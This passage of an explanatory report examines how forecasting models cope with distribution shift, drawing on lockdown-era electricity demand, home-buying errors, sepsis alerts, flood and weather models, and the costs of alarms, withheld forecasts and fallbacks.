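### How quickly the electricity forecasts recovered

Obst and colleagues tested several ways to update the French model. One was a Kalman filter, which multiplies each of the model's curves by a factor and adjusts these factors after every new observation. In the simplest case, with one factor and a curve value of 1, the update is

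new factor = old factor + P / (P + σ²) · (latest forecast error)

Here P is the filter's uncertainty about the factor, and σ² is the variance of the noise in demand. If σ² is 1, raising P from 0.01 to 1 increases the correction from about 1% of the latest error to 50%. The team raised P sharply at the start of lockdown to make the model adapt faster. The table shows the average percentage error of this method and others.

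| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, uncertainty raised at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjustment from Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

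By the second period, the best methods were almost as accurate as the standard model had been before lockdown. The team developed these methods after the crisis began and tested them on past data, so the results show what accuracy was possible, but not how accurate EDF's forecasts were at the time.

US operators also took weeks or months to adjust. On 3 April, RTO Insider's *MISO Deepens Insights into Pandemic Impact* (2020) reported that the Midwestern operator's forecasts were gradually improving. Slides by Alonge and Edelson (2020), *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, show that New York's operator was still comparing a special COVID-19 model with its usual one in late June.

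### Data from Italy and from mobile populations

Data from a place where conditions changed earlier can help a model on the first day of a shift, when there are no new local outcomes to update it on. Italy's national lockdown began a week before France's. Obst and colleagues updated a model of Italian electricity demand on the lockdown data, scaled the changes in its coefficients to French demand and added them to the French model. Over the first two days, this reduced the RMSE from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. The adjusted model did badly later because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

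Data on people's movements also helped. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) describes a test that used such data to correct day-ahead forecasts, through a linear regression fitted to the forecasts' errors during the pandemic. The paper reports that the movement data improved accuracy by nearly 25% to 40%, and helped more than electricity prices or confirmed COVID-19 cases did.

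Adding mobility as a predictor turns part of a concept shift into a change in the input, as counting rivals would for the ice-cream kiosk. But developers still need some outcomes from the new conditions to learn how mobility affects demand. In *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) addressed the shortage of such outcomes by sharing data between regions in the United States and Europe. They report that their forecasts outperformed conventional ones more than threefold in simulations.

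### Errors in the same direction

A company that makes thousands of decisions can absorb large forecast errors if they are independent, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. A distribution shift can push all the errors the same way. If each of n errors has a standard deviation σ and every pair has a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

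Suppose a company buys 9,680 homes and its forecast error for each has a standard deviation of $30,000. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about $305 per home, or $3 million in total. With a correlation of 0.2 between errors, the standard deviation rises to about $13,400 per home, or $130 million in total. Buying more homes would then hardly reduce the average error, because a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every purchase.

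The French electricity results show that adding a less accurate model can improve a combined forecast if it errs in the opposite direction from the others. Obst and colleagues included a version that treated every day as a Saturday. Its error in the first month of lockdown was 6.09%, worse than the standard model's. But it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so adding it to the weighted mix cut the error from 3.01% to 2.54%. In the second period, adding it raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

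### Late outcomes

Electricity forecasters could correct their models within weeks because they learn actual demand almost immediately. A company that buys homes to resell has to wait until a home sells to check its forecast. If it buys 100 homes a week and each takes 26 weeks to resell, it buys 2,600 homes before it sees the first outcome. Early sales can also mislead it, because the homes that sell fastest are probably the ones in greatest demand. A forecaster that learns only from completed sales would then be too optimistic about the unsold homes.

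Hospitals learn sooner whether a patient became seriously ill, but they may disagree about whether the cause was sepsis. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses complained, before anyone had published an estimate of the model's accuracy during the pandemic. A hospital can count alerts every day without waiting for outcomes, so a sudden rise is a useful early sign of trouble, though the cause could be either a less accurate model or sicker patients.

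### Actions that change the data

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcomes that developers later use to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics and the patient showed signs of organ damage. An alert may prompt a clinician to order both, so the alert can be scored as correct for a patient who would otherwise not have been counted. But if early treatment prevents organ damage, a correct warning is scored as a false alarm.

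Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the first effect may have inflated the revised model's accuracy. It may also have favoured that model over the original, which was running silently and so could not influence clinicians. A large bias is less likely because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model before they introduced the revised one, and the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to past levels afterwards.

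In housing, the buyer's offers determine which outcomes it sees. It learns the resale price of a home it bought, but not what it would have earned on a home whose owner refused its offer. If it retrains its model only on its own resales, homes it overpaid for will be overrepresented in the data. Electricity demand provides a cleaner test because a supplier's forecast has little effect on how much power people use the next day.

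## Adapting the model or withholding the forecast

Each remedy for a distribution shift suits only some kinds of shift. French electricity forecasters needed demand data from the lockdown because the relation between one day's demand and the next had changed. When rain is heavier than any in a flood model's records, there are no such data to learn from, so the forecast depends on the model's structure.

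| Remedy | Shift it can address | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent data | Covariate or concept shift that has already begun | Enough outcomes from the new conditions |
| Per-window normalisation | A new level or scale | Patterns that continue the same way at every level |
| Adding a predictor | Concept shift with a measurable cause | Past cases in which that predictor varied |
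| Known equations | Inputs beyond the training range | Equations that still hold there |
| Guidance | A change whose overall size the user knows | Learned local relations that still hold |
| Generated extremes | Events with few or no training cases | A generator that stays realistic beyond its own training data |
| Withholding the forecast | Any shift that an alarm detects | A better fallback |

### How much old data to keep

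Developers can keep all the old cases and add new ones after a pure covariate shift, because the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. After a concept shift, old cases bias the model towards a relation that no longer holds, but there may be too few new cases to replace them.

Suppose the ice-cream kiosk forecasts its average daily sales, and individual days vary around that average with a standard deviation σ. A rival opened k days ago and changed the average by δ. The owner can average the k new days alone, or include m older days as well. The expected squared error of the estimated average is

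new days only: σ²/k

new and old days: δ² · m²/(k + m)² + σ²/(k + m)

Adding old days reduces the random error but introduces a bias. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that the old days help only if

δ² < σ² · (1/k + 1/m)

With σ = 20, seven new days and 21 old ones, including the old days reduces the typical error if the average changed by less than 8.7 ice creams. If the average fell by 100, the typical error is 7.6 using only the new days and 75 using all 28. After four weeks of new data, including the same 21 old days helps only if the average changed by less than 5.8.

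The owner doesn't know δ and has to estimate it from the same few days. The owner can try several window lengths and keep the one that best forecasts the latest outcomes, or give older cases gradually less weight. A model with many parameters also needs more new data. In a linear regression, the estimation error for familiar inputs grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, so a model with ten coefficients needs about 70 days to match the precision that a model with one coefficient reaches in seven. This is a reason to adjust only a few parameters at first, as the French team's Kalman filter did.

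Recent data help only if they resemble the cases the model will forecast. A module trained on San Diego's weekday traffic made weekend forecasts worse. A short training window can also exclude the only flood or heatwave in the data, leaving the model less prepared for the next one.

### What normalisation gains and loses

Per-window normalisation needs no new outcomes, because it removes the level and scale of each input before the model receives it. Berthelier and colleagues tested it on customers and sensors absent from the training data, over a later period. Their main model, PatchTST, is a neural network that reads a series in short segments. The table shows PatchTST's mean squared error when forecasting 24 hours from the previous 168. Standard normalisation uses one mean and one standard deviation for all the training data.

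| Dataset | No normalisation | Standard | Per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.27 |

The gain for electricity is so large partly because PatchTST never learned to forecast these data without normalisation. The same failure inflates the study's average improvement of 71%, which is measured against the unnormalised model. A simpler linear model could forecast electricity without normalisation. Given 504 hours of input, per-window normalisation cut the linear model's error from 1.70 to 0.96 and PatchTST's from 60.82 to 0.52.

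For traffic, per-window normalisation was 12% to 18% worse than standard normalisation in all four combinations of input length and horizon. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that it made the training and test periods less alike, because their measure of the distance between the two periods rose from 0.32 to 0.92. But that measure depends on the units of the data. Standard normalisation raised it to 1.39, even though it only subtracts one constant from every value and divides by another, which cannot make two periods less alike.

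Another explanation is that normalisation removed useful information about the level, as it did for the full tank. Developers could give the model each window's mean and standard deviation as extra predictors. It could then recognise a full tank, but a level absent from the training data would again be an unfamiliar input. Berthelier and colleagues say that no known way of restoring this information works for every type of model.

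The mean and standard deviation also do not capture changes in rhythm. A series that peaks once a day can have the same mean and standard deviation as one that peaks twice. Piao and colleagues address this with TIFO, which splits each window into waves of different frequencies. For each frequency, it divides the average strength across the training windows by the standard deviation of that strength. A small network uses these scores to weight each frequency, with the aim of favouring stable ones. The method relies on rhythms that were stable in training remaining stable.

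On one dataset of electricity transformer temperatures, TIFO reduced a neural network's squared error by 55%, from 0.633 to 0.283. Per-window normalisation alone reduced it to 0.294, so TIFO's error was only about 4% lower. With a simpler linear model, TIFO's error was 27% lower than with per-window normalisation.

### Predictors that explain a changing relation

Normalisation alone cannot correct a concept shift. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, add a second step that uses related series. They reason that a relation can appear to change because the forecaster lacks information about the forecast period. Next week's flu cases, for example, may depend on next week's weather.

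During training, the ShifTS method has access to the future values of the related series. It cuts these series into overlapping pieces and learns which pieces are consistently related to the outcome. It combines those pieces into a new variable and trains the forecaster to predict that variable from past data. After training, ShifTS uses the predicted variable to help produce the final forecast.

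The table shows the mean squared error of Crossformer, another neural network, averaged over four horizons.

| Data | Original | Per-window normalisation | ShifTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness | 3.705 | 0.815 | 0.668 |
| Exchange rates | 0.819 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| First transformer, hourly | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| Second transformer, hourly | 0.937 | 0.205 | 0.194 |

Normalisation alone accounted for 95% to 99% of the improvement. The second step reduced the remaining error by 18% for influenza but by only 1% for exchange rates. On iTransformer, a newer model that already normalises each window, the full method reduced errors by about 5% to 15%. The gains tended to be larger where the related series contained more information about the outcome during the forecast period.

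Zhao and colleagues left out the usual traffic, electricity and weather datasets because their distributions barely shift, so the results do not show how ShifTS would perform on them. The method also depends on relationships that stayed consistent throughout the training data continuing to hold. If a rival opens beside the kiosk for the first time, none of the earlier data reflects its effect.

### Equations with learned parts

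A hybrid model combines known equations with parts that developers fit to data. Suppose the engineer knows that the tank holds 20 cubic metres and writes

next volume = min(20, current volume + q)

Fitting the model to the records sets only q, the volume pumped each hour, which is 2 cubic metres. The model then correctly forecasts 20 cubic metres at hour 15 because the equation includes the tank's capacity, even though the records contain no hour in which the tank was already full. If someone has since enlarged the tank to 40 cubic metres, the forecast is 10 cubic metres too low because the equation still uses the old capacity.

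More complex hybrids follow the same principle. NeuralGCM, for example, computes the large-scale motion of the atmosphere from equations and uses neural networks for other processes. The neural networks can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, but the equations limit how the whole model responds.

The hybrid flood model, which assumes that stored water drains in proportion to its amount, responded to the artificial Swiss storms far more plausibly than the pure neural network. But requiring a model to conserve water did not by itself improve forecasts of rare US floods. The requirement rules out some impossible forecasts but still allows many wrong ones, such as those that release the water on the wrong day.

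Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026), in *WIND*, tested a weather model with and without a rule that keeps the total mass of dry air constant. The mass stayed constant throughout a four-year run with the rule, but began to drift after about 200 simulated days without it. However, the rule made almost no difference to the accuracy of 14-day forecasts from 100 starting dates.

### Guiding a weather model towards a warmer climate

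The AI weather models that started from a warmer world drifted back towards the climate of their training data. WIND counters this drift by imposing a warmer average while it produces the forecast. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until a sequence of weather maps remains. At each step, it computes

∇ log p(Z | Y) = ∇ log p(Z) + ∇ log p(Y | Z)

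Z is the noisy sequence of maps and Y is a condition that the user sets, such as the global average temperature. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. The first term on the right moves the maps towards weather like that in the training data, and the second moves them towards meeting the condition. Because the condition applies only to global averages, temperature and humidity can still vary from place to place.

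Aich and colleagues tested this on Storm Bernd, which struck Germany in July 2021. They raised the starting temperature by 2 °C and the humidity by 14%, roughly the extra water vapour that air can hold when it is 2 °C warmer. They then made 50 forecasts of the next 24 hours with guidance and 50 without. Peak rainfall exceeded that of the unaltered storm by 13.9% with guidance, but by only 7.0% without it.

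The guided result matches the theoretical 14%, but the team had imposed almost the same increase in humidity. Since the winds changed by less than 1%, a similar increase in rain is unsurprising. The experiment shows that guidance preserves a change the user specifies, which is useful for exploring scenarios. It is weak evidence that the model can predict how storms respond to warming, because it covers one storm, warms the whole world uniformly and has no observed warmer storm for comparison. The model also underestimated the real Storm Bernd, an error that Aich and colleagues attribute partly to its coarse grid.

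Guidance also requires the user to know the new average in advance, and the model still derives local details from relations learned in the present climate.

### Generated storms as additional cases

If a forecaster fails because its training data contains no strong storms, developers could add artificial ones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates such storms for southeast Texas. It takes the first hours of rain and a description of the storm to generate, and produces hourly rainfall maps for the rest of the storm.

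To test it on unseen extremes, Tsao and colleagues removed the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. They gave the generator the opening rain of each removed storm and a general instruction to produce an extreme storm, but not the removed storm's duration or intensity. For a typical removed storm, 34% of the 32 generated versions were within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and peak rainfall.

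The generator therefore went beyond its training storms, but its storms tended to be too long and too wet. For Harvey, it produced 64 versions from a single hour of rain. Their median 24-hour total over two Houston watersheds was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Those data come from a weather model's one-hour forecasts, not direct measurements.

Tsao and colleagues intended these storms for testing flood defences and did not train a forecaster on them. In their introduction, they report that adding generated storms to 12 historical ones raised the share of later flood responses with a close match from 60% to 76%. In the detailed results, they give 72% and 97%, and explain that they used altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output. Neither pair of figures is reliable evidence of what StormGen adds.

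The best evidence for training on artificial extremes is still the report that as few as five simulated ones improved an AI weather model's forecasts. A forecaster trained on StormGen's output would probably learn StormGen's bias towards wet storms. It could also learn the wrong frequency of extremes. If 10 of 1,000 historical storms are extreme and developers add 90 generated extremes, the share of extremes rises from 1% to 9%. A model trained on that mix would overestimate the probability of an extreme whenever a storm's early stages leave its outcome uncertain. Giving each extreme storm a tenth of the weight of an ordinary one during training would restore the original balance.

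### Withholding and the reportable rate

When none of these remedies is available, the developer can withhold forecasts that are likely to be bad. The reportable rate is the expected share of forecasts that remain usable. A rule that withholds nearly everything can make the remaining forecasts very accurate, but it also makes the forecaster almost useless.

*When Should You Trust Your Predictions?* gives the example of a model that sorted 50 test cases into two classes and got 39 right, or 78%. The chapter then withheld the nine cases to which the model gave a probability between 35% and 65%. This lowered the reportable rate, the share of cases that receive a forecast, to 82%. The model was right on 33 of the remaining 41 cases, or 80%, so withholding removed six correct answers to avoid three wrong ones.

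Alarms based on distance from the training data have a similar drawback. Suppose a forecaster issues 365 forecasts a year, five of them for novel inputs. An alarm sounds when an input is farther out than 95% of the training cases, and it detects 90% of the novel inputs, or 4.5 a year on average. The other 360 inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so 5% of them, or 18 on average, also set off the alarm. Only about one alarm in five is therefore correct.

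| Threshold | Novel inputs detected | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Reportable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 90% | 4.5 | 18 | 20% | 94% |
| 99th percentile | 90% | 4.5 | 3.6 | 56% | 98% |
| 99th percentile | 60% | 3 | 3.6 | 45% | 98% |

The 99th percentile is clearly better if the alarm still detects 90% of the novel inputs, but raising the threshold can only lower detection or leave it unchanged. Developers can count false alarms on ordinary data, but to estimate detection they need examples of novel inputs, which are scarce by definition. They could leave known unusual periods out of the training data and check how many of those days trigger the alarm, though the next unusual period may be different.

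A true alarm in this example means only that the input is novel. The forecast may still be good, as it was for the Dubai storm.

### Missed and false warnings

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C_miss be the loss from relying on a forecast for a novel input without a warning, and C_false the cost of an unnecessary warning. If an input has probability p of being novel, the expected loss without a warning is p · C_miss, and the expected cost of an unnecessary warning is (1 − p) · C_false. Warning is cheaper on average when

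p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false warning costs an electricity supplier €100 in analyst time and a missed one costs it €5,000. A warning is then worthwhile if the input has more than a 2% chance of being novel. For a ferry company that cancels a sailing after each warning, those costs might be €400 and €500, which raises the threshold to 44%. The table gives the expected yearly cost of both mistakes, using the alarm rates above.

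| Rule | Electricity supplier | Ferry company |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | €25,000 | €2,500 |
| 95th percentile, 90% detected | €4,300 | €7,450 |
| 99th percentile, 90% detected | €2,860 | €1,690 |
| 99th percentile, 60% detected | €10,360 | €2,440 |

Raising the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile saves the supplier €1,440 in false warnings, but if detection falls below about 84%, the additional missed warnings cost more than that. The ferry company would lose money with the 95th-percentile threshold, because only a fifth of its cancellations would be justified. Even the 99th-percentile threshold barely pays for itself if it detects just 60% of novel inputs.

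### What to use instead

A transport company that receives no passenger forecast for tomorrow still has to decide how many trains to run. A fallback method for making such decisions should be less likely than the main model to fail under the same conditions.

The simplest fallback is to repeat the previous day's count, if it arrives in time. As a small comparison, the table shows the average absolute error, in passengers, at Chicago's Clark and Lake station from Tuesday to Saturday of the first week in each test period.

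| Forecast | August 2016 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 520 | 17,700 |
| Previous day's count | 3,200 | 560 |

Repeating the previous day was about six times worse than the regression in normal conditions, mainly because it predicted weekday numbers for Saturday. In June 2020 it was more than 30 times better than the regression. An alarm that switched between the two would have worked well in both weeks, although five days is a very small sample. A historical weekday average of about 21,000 passengers would not have helped in June 2020, because the pandemic had made it as outdated as the regression. A historical average is a better fallback where the usual pattern still holds, as on San Diego's weekends.

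A physics-based model suits unfamiliar weather because its equations do not come from past weather. It requires far more computing power, though, and it wasn't always more accurate in the tests on record-breaking heat. Most other fields, such as housing, have no equivalent model.

People can use information that the model lacks, such as the announcement of a lockdown. EDF's experts corrected the French electricity forecasts by hand for this reason. But people need time and cannot review thousands of forecasts a day. Their experience may also cover the new conditions no better than the training data does.

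Issuing a wider range is the least disruptive option, but the developer has to know how wide to make it. The regression's 95% interval for Monday 1 June 2020 was 15,900 to 24,300 passengers, and the actual count was two. Doubling the interval's width would still have left its lower end far above two. A range from zero to the busiest day on record would have included the outcome, and the transport company would have known from it that it had to plan without a useful forecast.

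### Tracking recent errors as well

An input alarm would miss a rival opening near the ice-cream kiosk, so the owner also needs to track the forecast errors.

A simple tracker averages the last seven errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Suppose the errors normally average zero, are independent and have a standard deviation of 10. The seven-day average then has a standard deviation of 10/√7, or about 3.8, and the owner could set an alarm to go off at three times that, about 11.3. If the rival makes every forecast 100 too high, the first bad day raises the average by about 14 and will probably trigger the alarm. If the forecasts are only 20 too high, the alarm will typically take about four days to go off. A shift that makes errors larger in both directions barely changes this average, so the owner should also track the average size of the errors.

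The two alarms complement each other because the input alarm can sound before the outcome is known, while the error tracker responds to any cause of sustained error. Large errors on ordinary inputs suggest that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed or that a predictor is missing, so the developer should look for a new variable or retrain on recent outcomes. If the input alarm sounds repeatedly but errors stay small, this suggests that the model handles the new inputs well, and the developer can add those cases to the reference distribution so that the alarm stops sounding for them.

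Probably neither alarm would have gone off on the first day of the French lockdown, and adaptive conformal intervals would have widened only after a miss. A single unusual event, such as a traffic jam after an accident, may be over before the average error has risen much. Errors that affect a small group of patients can also go unnoticed in a hospital-wide average.

Closing some of these gaps requires information from outside the forecasting system. The French government announced the lockdown before it took effect, so a supplier could have withheld or adjusted its forecasts if someone had been responsible for working out how the news affected the model.
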